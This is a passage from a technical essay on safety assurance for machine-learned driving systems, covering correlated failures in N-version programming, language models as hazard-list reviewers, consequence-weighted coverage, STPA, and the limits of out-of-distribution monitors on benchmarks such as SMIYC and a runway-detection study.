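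Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of the method, and three of his former students disputed the experiment, saying that the student programmers had worked casually, on a small problem and with too little testing. They also pointed to an experiment at UCLA in which six programs had 82 faults before acceptance, with only one identical pair. Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, answered that different faults can make programs fail on the same input, so counting identical faults cannot show that programs fail independently. By their account, the UCLA researchers published no test of independence, and their 64-page specification prescribed so much of the design that the programs had little room to differ.

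They also cited a NASA study of 20 programs from four universities. The study used a development method close to the critics' own, and one of the critics took part. It also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently. This is the strongest reply because the study tested the claim that a better method would have changed the result. The critics may still be right that careful development reduces shared faults, but neither side had tested this in a controlled comparison.

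Knight and Leveson claimed only that the failures were not independent. Voting still helped. A single program failed on about 700 inputs in a million on average, and a majority vote among three failed on about 40. If the failures had been independent, the vote would have failed on about one. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, add that no experiment could justify assuming independence at the very low failure rates that life-critical systems need.

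This evidence is partly encouraging for reviewers of a list. Only one reviewer has to notice the pram, whereas a vote needs a majority to be right. On every input, at most eight programs failed and at least 19 were right. However, the experiment was easier than reviewing a list, because all the programmers received the same 15 launch conditions and nobody asked them whether a sixteenth was missing.

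One could vary the specification as well as the programmers. Knight and Leveson mention an earlier experiment that used three specifications, each in a different language, but they call the independence "syntactic only" because one person wrote all three. Rewording an attribute list or rearranging it under a new taxonomy has the same weakness.

### Language models as reviewers

A language model might serve as an outside team, since it can list possible omissions in minutes and its training text covers far more than car engineering. *Assurance 2.0* anticipated in 2020 that automation would help search for defeaters. How much a model adds depends on whether it overlooks the same things as the people who wrote the list.

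Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with AI coding agents in place of students in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, using the same specification, 200 acceptance tests and a million random inputs. They produced 69 programs by combining five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the programs passed the acceptance tests. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

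Using a different agent system made little difference. Among pairs of programs that both failed at least once, 34 of the 52 pairs from the same system (65 percent) failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 87 of the 158 pairs from different systems (55 percent). Most of the faults came from two launch conditions that test whether three points fit inside a circle. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, although a smaller circle sometimes contains them.

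Majority voting among three programs reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131 per million. Of the 17,296 groups of three, 11,844 never failed. Most of these (10,296) contained at least two programs that never failed on their own, so the benefit came largely from failure-free programs outvoting a faulty one.

A team that asks three language models to review its list should not count the answers as three independent reviews. The models may agree because their training text overlaps, which Ron and colleagues name as a possible cause of shared errors. Newer models will probably make fewer mistakes, but they could still share the ones that remain.

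People and models may also make mistakes in the same places. In 1986, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when precision is limited. In 2026, some programs written by Gemini models compared the complementary angle and also gave wrong answers in borderline cases. The mistakes are different, but both involve comparing angles with limited precision.

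Ron and colleagues studied programming, where every input has a right answer. They did not measure how often a model notices a missing hazard. A team could test that directly by giving a model an old attribute list and asking what it lacks. The test would be fair only if the omission came to light after the model's training data ended. For example, any current model can suggest adding electric scooters to an old list because its training data already covers them. A team should also avoid having the same model draft and review the list, since it would be likely to miss the same hazards both times.

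### Which reviewer adds most

Return to the example with 80 factors, 20 of which nobody in the field would think of. Groups A and B have named 50 between them, which leaves ten that the field could find and 20 that it could not. Compare two possible additional reviewers:

- *An expert from the same field* finds half of the 60 factors visible to the field. On average, five of them are new.
- *An outsider* finds only a fifth of the factors, but is equally likely to find any of the 80. She names 16, of which ten are already listed, two are among the ten that the field could find, and four are among the 20 that it could not. Six are new.

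The outsider adds more, although she knows much less. Her list also corrects the estimate. Ten of her 16 factors are among the 50 already named, which gives 50 × 16 / 10 = 80, the true total. Experts from the same field could never add more than ten factors between them, however many the team hired, and their growing agreement would make the list look complete.

For a pedestrian detector, useful outsiders might be parents, wheelchair users, market porters or police officers who investigate collisions. Many of their suggestions will make no difference to a camera, so engineers still have to sort them. The outsiders should make their lists before they see the team's, because people who are given a list tend to overlook what it leaves out, as the experiment with car faults showed.

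Reviewers with different training help find factors that nobody has thought of, while reviewers with different incentives help with factors that people know about but have left out. Garrick thought such omissions were much of the problem in mature fields. Uber's test drivers routinely met people crossing outside crosswalks, so it took no special knowledge to see that the software's assumptions left out such crossings. A reviewer from the same field could have objected if she had access to the design and nothing to lose by delaying the cars. An insurer has a reason to raise such objections because it pays for crashes.

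Even a reviewer with a very different background will find it hard to list a factor that affects only the network, so the team still has to examine the detector's own failures.

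## Does weighting coverage by consequence get round the problem?

A defender of completeness claims can accept that every list has gaps but argue that most of them don't matter. On this view, a safety case only has to show that the risk is acceptable, so the data only need to cover what could cause serious harm. Lewis and colleagues set a similar standard for reactor analysts, asking for reasonable assurance that only small contributions to the risk were missing.

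To build this into a coverage figure, engineers give each listed item a weight:

weight = exposure × severity

Exposure is how often the system meets the item, and severity is how much harm would follow if the system handled it badly. Consequence-weighted coverage is then

(summed weights of covered items) / (summed weights of all listed items)

Plain coverage is the same fraction with all weights equal. In this example, exposure is the number of encounters per 1,000 km, and severity runs from 1 to 10.

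| Listed item | Exposure | Severity | Weight | Enough data? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People crossing a fast road | 1 | 10 | 10 | yes |
| People crossing a car park | 5 | 1 | 5 | yes |
| People in a loading bay | 1 | 1 | 1 | no |

Plain coverage is 2/3, or 67 percent. Weighted coverage is 15/16, or 94 percent, because the team lacks data only on the loading bay, which adds little risk. If the team lacked data on the fast road instead, plain coverage would still be 67 percent, but weighted coverage would drop to 6/16, or 38 percent. The weighted figure is therefore a better guide to what the team should collect next.

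But the team overlooked people who walk along the edge of the fast road when roadworks block the pavement. The car meets them 0.8 times per 1,000 km, with a severity of 10, so their weight is 8. If the data contain no such people, the true weighted coverage is 15/24, or 62.5 percent. The team still reports 94 percent because its sum includes only listed items, so weighting alone does not answer the objection.

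Weighting does show how much unlisted risk the data can omit before coverage falls below 90 percent. If the data lack unlisted items with a total weight of u, true weighted coverage is 15/(16 + u). This stays at or above 90 percent only if u is at most 0.67, about 4 percent of the listed total. The team needs separate evidence that u is that small.

Even if each unlisted factor is rare and so has a tiny weight, many of them together can greatly reduce coverage, which is Koopman's heavy-tail problem. Suppose one in 500 of the people crossing the fast road is pushing a pram, and the data lack prams. These people already count under a covered item, so 0.02 of that item's weight belongs in the uncovered part, and coverage falls from 93.75 to about 93.6 percent. But 400 factors of that size, each affecting different people, would move a weight of 8 and leave coverage at 7/16, or about 44 percent.

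### Who sets the weights

The team that wrote the list usually sets the weights too. Suppose it gave the loading bay a severity of 1 because it imagined cars moving slowly, but they drive through fast and the severity should be 10. With the corrected weight, coverage is 15/25, or 60 percent, slightly worse than after the roadworks omission, although nothing is missing from the list. Waymo made an error of this kind when it underestimated floods on faster roads. Separate raters may catch such errors, but raters with the same training may also share them.

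A criterion can avoid the list by covering all inputs. Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, states one for systems under ISO 21448:

P(the system meets its guarantees, given that the input meets the assumptions) ≥ AC

Here AC is the lowest acceptable probability. The criterion weights every possible input by how likely it is, so people beside roadworks count whether or not anybody listed them. It doesn't include severity, though a team could demand a higher AC where the harm would be worse. But Burton says nobody can characterise the probabilities perfectly for anything as complex as automated driving. In practice, engineers measure a failure rate on a sample, and the quality of the result depends on how well the sample matches real driving.

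### Reasoning backward from harm

Engineers can also start from the harm instead of its causes. A car can injure people in only a few ways. It can strike something, something can strike it, it can leave the road, or its occupants can be hurt inside it, for example by sudden braking or a fire. Someone might forget one of these, but people with different backgrounds would probably write similar lists, because a car generally has to touch a person, or set something else in motion, to injure them. The causes have no comparable limit. A pram, a costume, low sun or a fault in the network could each lead to a car striking a person.

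Safety engineers sometimes draw this as a bow-tie, with causes on the left, a dangerous event in the middle and its consequences on the right, and add barriers across the lines that connect them. Collecting pictures of prams is a barrier against one cause. A barrier close to the event, such as an emergency brake that reacts to any solid object, can stop many causes from leading to it, including ones nobody has drawn. Burton loosely bases an analysis of learned systems on this diagram. In that analysis, design-time measures, such as balanced training data, suppress the causes of errors, and measures in operation keep the remaining errors from becoming dangerous.

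System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is a systematic method that starts from losses. Nancy Leveson, who ran the experiment with 27 programs with John Knight, developed it. Its four steps are:

1. *Name the losses and hazards.* A loss might be a death or injury, and a hazard that could lead to it is the car getting too close to a person.
2. *Draw the control structure.* This shows who or what gives commands, what the commands act on, and what information comes back. For example, the driving software commands the brakes and gets information from the detector.
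3. *Find the unsafe control actions.* For each command, analysts ask how it could lead to a hazard.
4. *Explain how each unsafe action could come about.* Possible reasons include missing information, a wrong assumption in the software, or a command that the brakes don't carry out.

In the third step, analysts consider four ways in which a command can be unsafe. For the brakes, they might write:

| Way the command can be unsafe | Example |
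|---|---|
| Not given | Someone is in the car's path and the software doesn't brake |
| Given when it causes a hazard | The car brakes hard for a shadow with a lorry close behind |
| Too early, too late or in the wrong order | The car brakes when it can no longer stop in time |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The car sets off before the person has left its lane |

Waymo's failures with school buses and the police officer belong in the last row, because the cars stopped correctly and then drove on. An analyst could have written that row without thinking of either case. The engineers designed the commands, so they can list them all, which they can't do for street scenes. Combining the five commands with the four ways gives 20 questions.

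The analysts then turn each unsafe action into a constraint, such as "the car must brake for any solid object in its path that it cannot steer around". This constraint doesn't mention pedestrians, so it also applies to prams. But in the fourth step, analysts have to list reasons why the software might fail to brake, and that list is open-ended too. They also have to judge which losses to include, and a team that names only collisions would overlook a car that stops in front of an ambulance.

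### Safeguards that work whatever the cause

The benefit of a safeguard close to the harm is easy to calculate. In an earlier example, the camera-based detector missed half of the people with prams and 2 percent of everybody else. Suppose the team adds a radar check for solid objects that misses 1 percent of people, whatever they are pushing. If the two fail independently, both miss only 0.5 percent of the people with prams, even if the team never thought of prams. If the radar instead misses a tenth of the people the camera misses, both miss 5 percent, which is still a tenth of the camera's miss rate.

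A second sensor is most useful for catching missed objects. Burton warns that, in operation, these may be harder to detect than false alarms, and that some classes of error may have no effective safeguard. If the system misses a person, later checks have nothing to examine unless another source of data, such as radar, shows that something is there.

The car also has to act on an object it can't classify. At Tempe, the software kept changing the woman's class, but a rule to slow down for any object in the path would not have depended on the class.

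Lower speed helps whatever the reason for a late detection. A car that takes one second to react and then brakes at 7 m/s² needs about 28 metres to stop from 50 km/h and about 13 metres from 30 km/h. If it detects a person 20 metres ahead, it stops in time from 30 km/h, but from 50 km/h it hits them at about 37 km/h. Burton lists reduced speed in certain weather as one of the measures outside the learned system that can allow a less demanding requirement on that system.

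A team can also narrow the operational design domain. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) report in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* that safety engineers who find a weakly covered area currently either do this or refine the requirements. Engineers have to name what they exclude, so they can't exclude prams without having thought of them. But if they exclude freeways, they also exclude every unlisted factor that occurs only on freeways. The car can then operate in fewer conditions, and something must detect when it has left its domain.

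If the car can't continue safely, it can make a safe stop in its lane or at the roadside. It first has to detect that something is wrong, which monitors for unfamiliar inputs are meant to do.

### How well monitors detect the unfamiliar

These monitors compare camera images with the training data. PixOOD, for example, divides an image into small patches and compares each one with 1,000 stored prototypes for each of 19 known classes, such as road or car. It flags any patch that doesn't plausibly fit a known class, so nobody has to list the unfamiliar objects.

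Researchers usually report the false-positive rate at a 95 percent detection rate, which is the share of normal pixels the monitor flags when its threshold is set to catch 95 percent of the unfamiliar ones. According to *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), an uninformative detector scores about 95 percent, so lower is better.

Many groups test on SMIYC, a benchmark from *SegmentMeIfYouCan* (2021). One of its tracks has 100 pictures with unusual objects anywhere in the scene. The other has obstacles on the road ahead, and every object there counts as an obstacle (*Perception Datasets for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Driving*, 2023), so it comes close to testing whether a monitor can find obstacles of any class. The two SMIYC results below come from *SAFe* (Delić, Runtas and colleagues, 2026) and *LARAD* (2026). In *Towards Real-Time PixOOD* (2026), De Martino, Aromolo and colleagues tested how the figures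 change under conditions closer to operation.

| Test | Source | Normal pixels flagged |
|---|---|---|
| SMIYC, obstacles on the road | Delić and colleagues | 0.04% |
| SMIYC, unusual objects anywhere | *LARAD* | 2.5% |
| LostAndFound, small obstacles, road area only | de Martino and colleagues | 1.8% |
| LostAndFound, the same pictures, whole frame | de Martino and colleagues | 70% |
| OSDaR-AR, artificial obstacles in railway scenes | de Martino and colleagues | 30% |

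The two LostAndFound rows come from the same monitor and the same 1,203 pictures. Benchmark scores for road obstacles usually leave out areas beyond the road, such as buildings and trees. De Martino and colleagues included these areas because a deployed system has to process the whole picture, and including them multiplied the false alarms. A car could ignore alarms away from the road, but only if it could reliably tell where the road is.

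Results also depend on where the training pictures come from. Delić and colleagues report tests on ISSU, a newer benchmark with its own training pictures. On one of its sets of road obstacles, a method called RbA flagged 1.7 percent of normal pixels after training on ISSU's pictures, and 69 percent after training on Cityscapes, a widely used set of city streets. RbA's rate for road obstacles on SMIYC is 0.1 percent. The new method in *SAFe* flagged only 1.7 percent after training on Cityscapes, but 17 to 20 percent when the task was to find unusual objects anywhere in the scene. So the best monitors have improved, but a good score on one benchmark is weak evidence about roads that look different.

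Finding the right pixels is also not the same as finding whole objects. *OoDIS* (2024) points out that pixel labels don't give later software, such as tracking or navigation, enough information. On road obstacles, Delić and colleagues reach an average precision (a score out of 100 that rewards finding targets with few false alarms) of 95.5 for pixels but 41.7 for whole objects, the best result in their comparison. *FindMeIfYouCan* (2025) also counts unknown objects that a detector overlooks or mistakes for known ones. *DriveOSS* (Yan, Bhanderi and colleagues, 2026) tested 3D perception on 52 real driving scenes and found that unseen objects remain a major challenge.

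Speed is another limitation. The method in *SAFe* takes 7.7 seconds per picture on a workstation graphics card, long enough for a car at 50 km/h to travel 107 metres. A refinement step takes three quarters of that time, so a faster version may be possible. De Martino and colleagues ran PixOOD at 75 pictures a second on a computer small enough for a vehicle, but only on smaller versions of the pictures. At that size it flagged 37 percent of normal pixels in the railway test.

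Even 0.04 percent may be too many. If the road fills half a million pixels, 0.04 percent is 200 pixels, enough for a patch of 14 by 14. A camera that takes 25 pictures a second takes 90,000 an hour. If one of those produced a false obstacle large enough to stop the car, the car would stop once an hour. Software can require an obstacle to persist over several pictures, but each extra picture delays the reaction to a real obstacle.

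### Three monitors on a runway

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, measured what monitors do for the system they protect. Their model locates the runway in pictures from an aircraft about to land. They put three monitors around it:

- *A domain monitor* checks whether the aircraft's position and attitude lie within the specified ranges.
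- *An input monitor* checks whether the picture's brightness, saturation, entropy (how varied its pixels are) and amount of edges lie within the usual range of the training pictures.
- *A model monitor* checks whether the network's internal values resemble those from its correct detections.

The model was wrong on 20.2 percent of 2,212 test pictures. With all three monitors, uncaught errors fell to 10.5 percent, but the monitors also rejected 31.1 percent of the pictures, although the model had handled them correctly.

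The monitors halved the uncaught errors, but they rejected 40.8 percent of all pictures to do so. Rejecting that many at random would have caught 8.2 of the 20.2 percentage points of errors, compared with the 9.7 the monitors caught. The model monitor did best by this test, rejecting 10.6 percent of the pictures and catching 4.0 points, against 2.1 by chance. The comparison is a little unfair to the domain monitor, which is meant to reject pictures from outside the domain even if the model handles them well. Dario and colleagues conclude that such monitors reject too many good inputs for use in safety-critical systems.

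Hodge and colleagues say one reason rejected inputs and errors match so loosely is that an unfamiliar input need not be unsafe, and a system can fail on a familiar one. They criticise researchers who treat a monitor's accuracy as a measure of safety, and note that a monitor that is right 99 percent of the time can still allow serious hazards in the other 1 percent.

### The safeguards have lists too

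The input monitor in the runway study has its own attribute list of brightness, saturation, entropy and edges. Dario and colleagues degraded the test pictures in five ways to test it. With a medium amount of ordinary blur, it rejected every picture, including the 57.9 percent that the model had handled correctly. With a medium amount of frosted blur, which looks like the view through frosted glass, the model was wrong on 38.6 percent of the pictures, and the monitor caught only 6.0 of those 38.6 percentage points. Presumably frosted blur leaves the four properties within their usual range, so the monitor's list misses it just as the pedestrian team's list misses prams. The domain monitor also had no information about weather or light, even though the domain requires clear daylight.

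The method in *SAFe* also depends on a list. To reduce false alarms, it cancels any alarm in an area that another model classifies as road, sidewalk, terrain, vegetation or sky. If that model misclassified a person under a green tarpaulin as vegetation, the method would cancel the alarm.

The 95 percent detection rate also depends on a list, though less obviously, because researchers choose the threshold after seeing the unfamiliar objects in the test, which they or their colleagues selected. A team on the road has to fix the threshold before it meets anything unlisted, so it can't know what share of such objects the monitor will catch. The monitor will probably catch objects that closely resemble familiar ones least often. For example, it may not flag a woman with a pram, because she looks a lot like a woman without one. Hodge and colleagues call the difference in performance between near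 and distant cases an open challenge.

The system's response to an alarm matters too. SMIRK doesn't brake for detections that its filter rejects as unfamiliar. If it slowed down for unfamiliar objects instead, the same alarm would provide protection, but the system would also brake unnecessarily more often.

### When stopping causes the harm

Stopping is safe only in some places. A car that stops in a fast lane may be hit from behind, and one that stops on a railway crossing is in more danger than before. An aircraft on its final approach can't stop, so a system that rejects a runway picture has to hand over to the pilot or climb away.

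Stopping can also go wrong because of a condition nobody planned for. In San Francisco in October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked, hit her and came to a stop. Its software misclassified the impact as a side collision and pulled over to get out of traffic. That is a sensible response to most collisions, but the pedestrian was under the car, which dragged her about six metres.

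Needless stops carry a risk even if each one is nearly harmless. If a monitor causes one needless stop per 1,000 km and one such stop in 100,000 kills somebody, the stops alone would cause one death per 100 million km, more than the one per 157 million km that Koopman gives for ordinary driving. With one needless stop per million km, they would cause one death per 100 billion km, and the monitor would probably be worth having. The monitor's rates here are invented, but a team can measure its own rate of needless stops within weeks, long before it could measure deaths.

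False alarms also tempt developers to weaken a safeguard, as Uber did when it delayed hard braking by a second.
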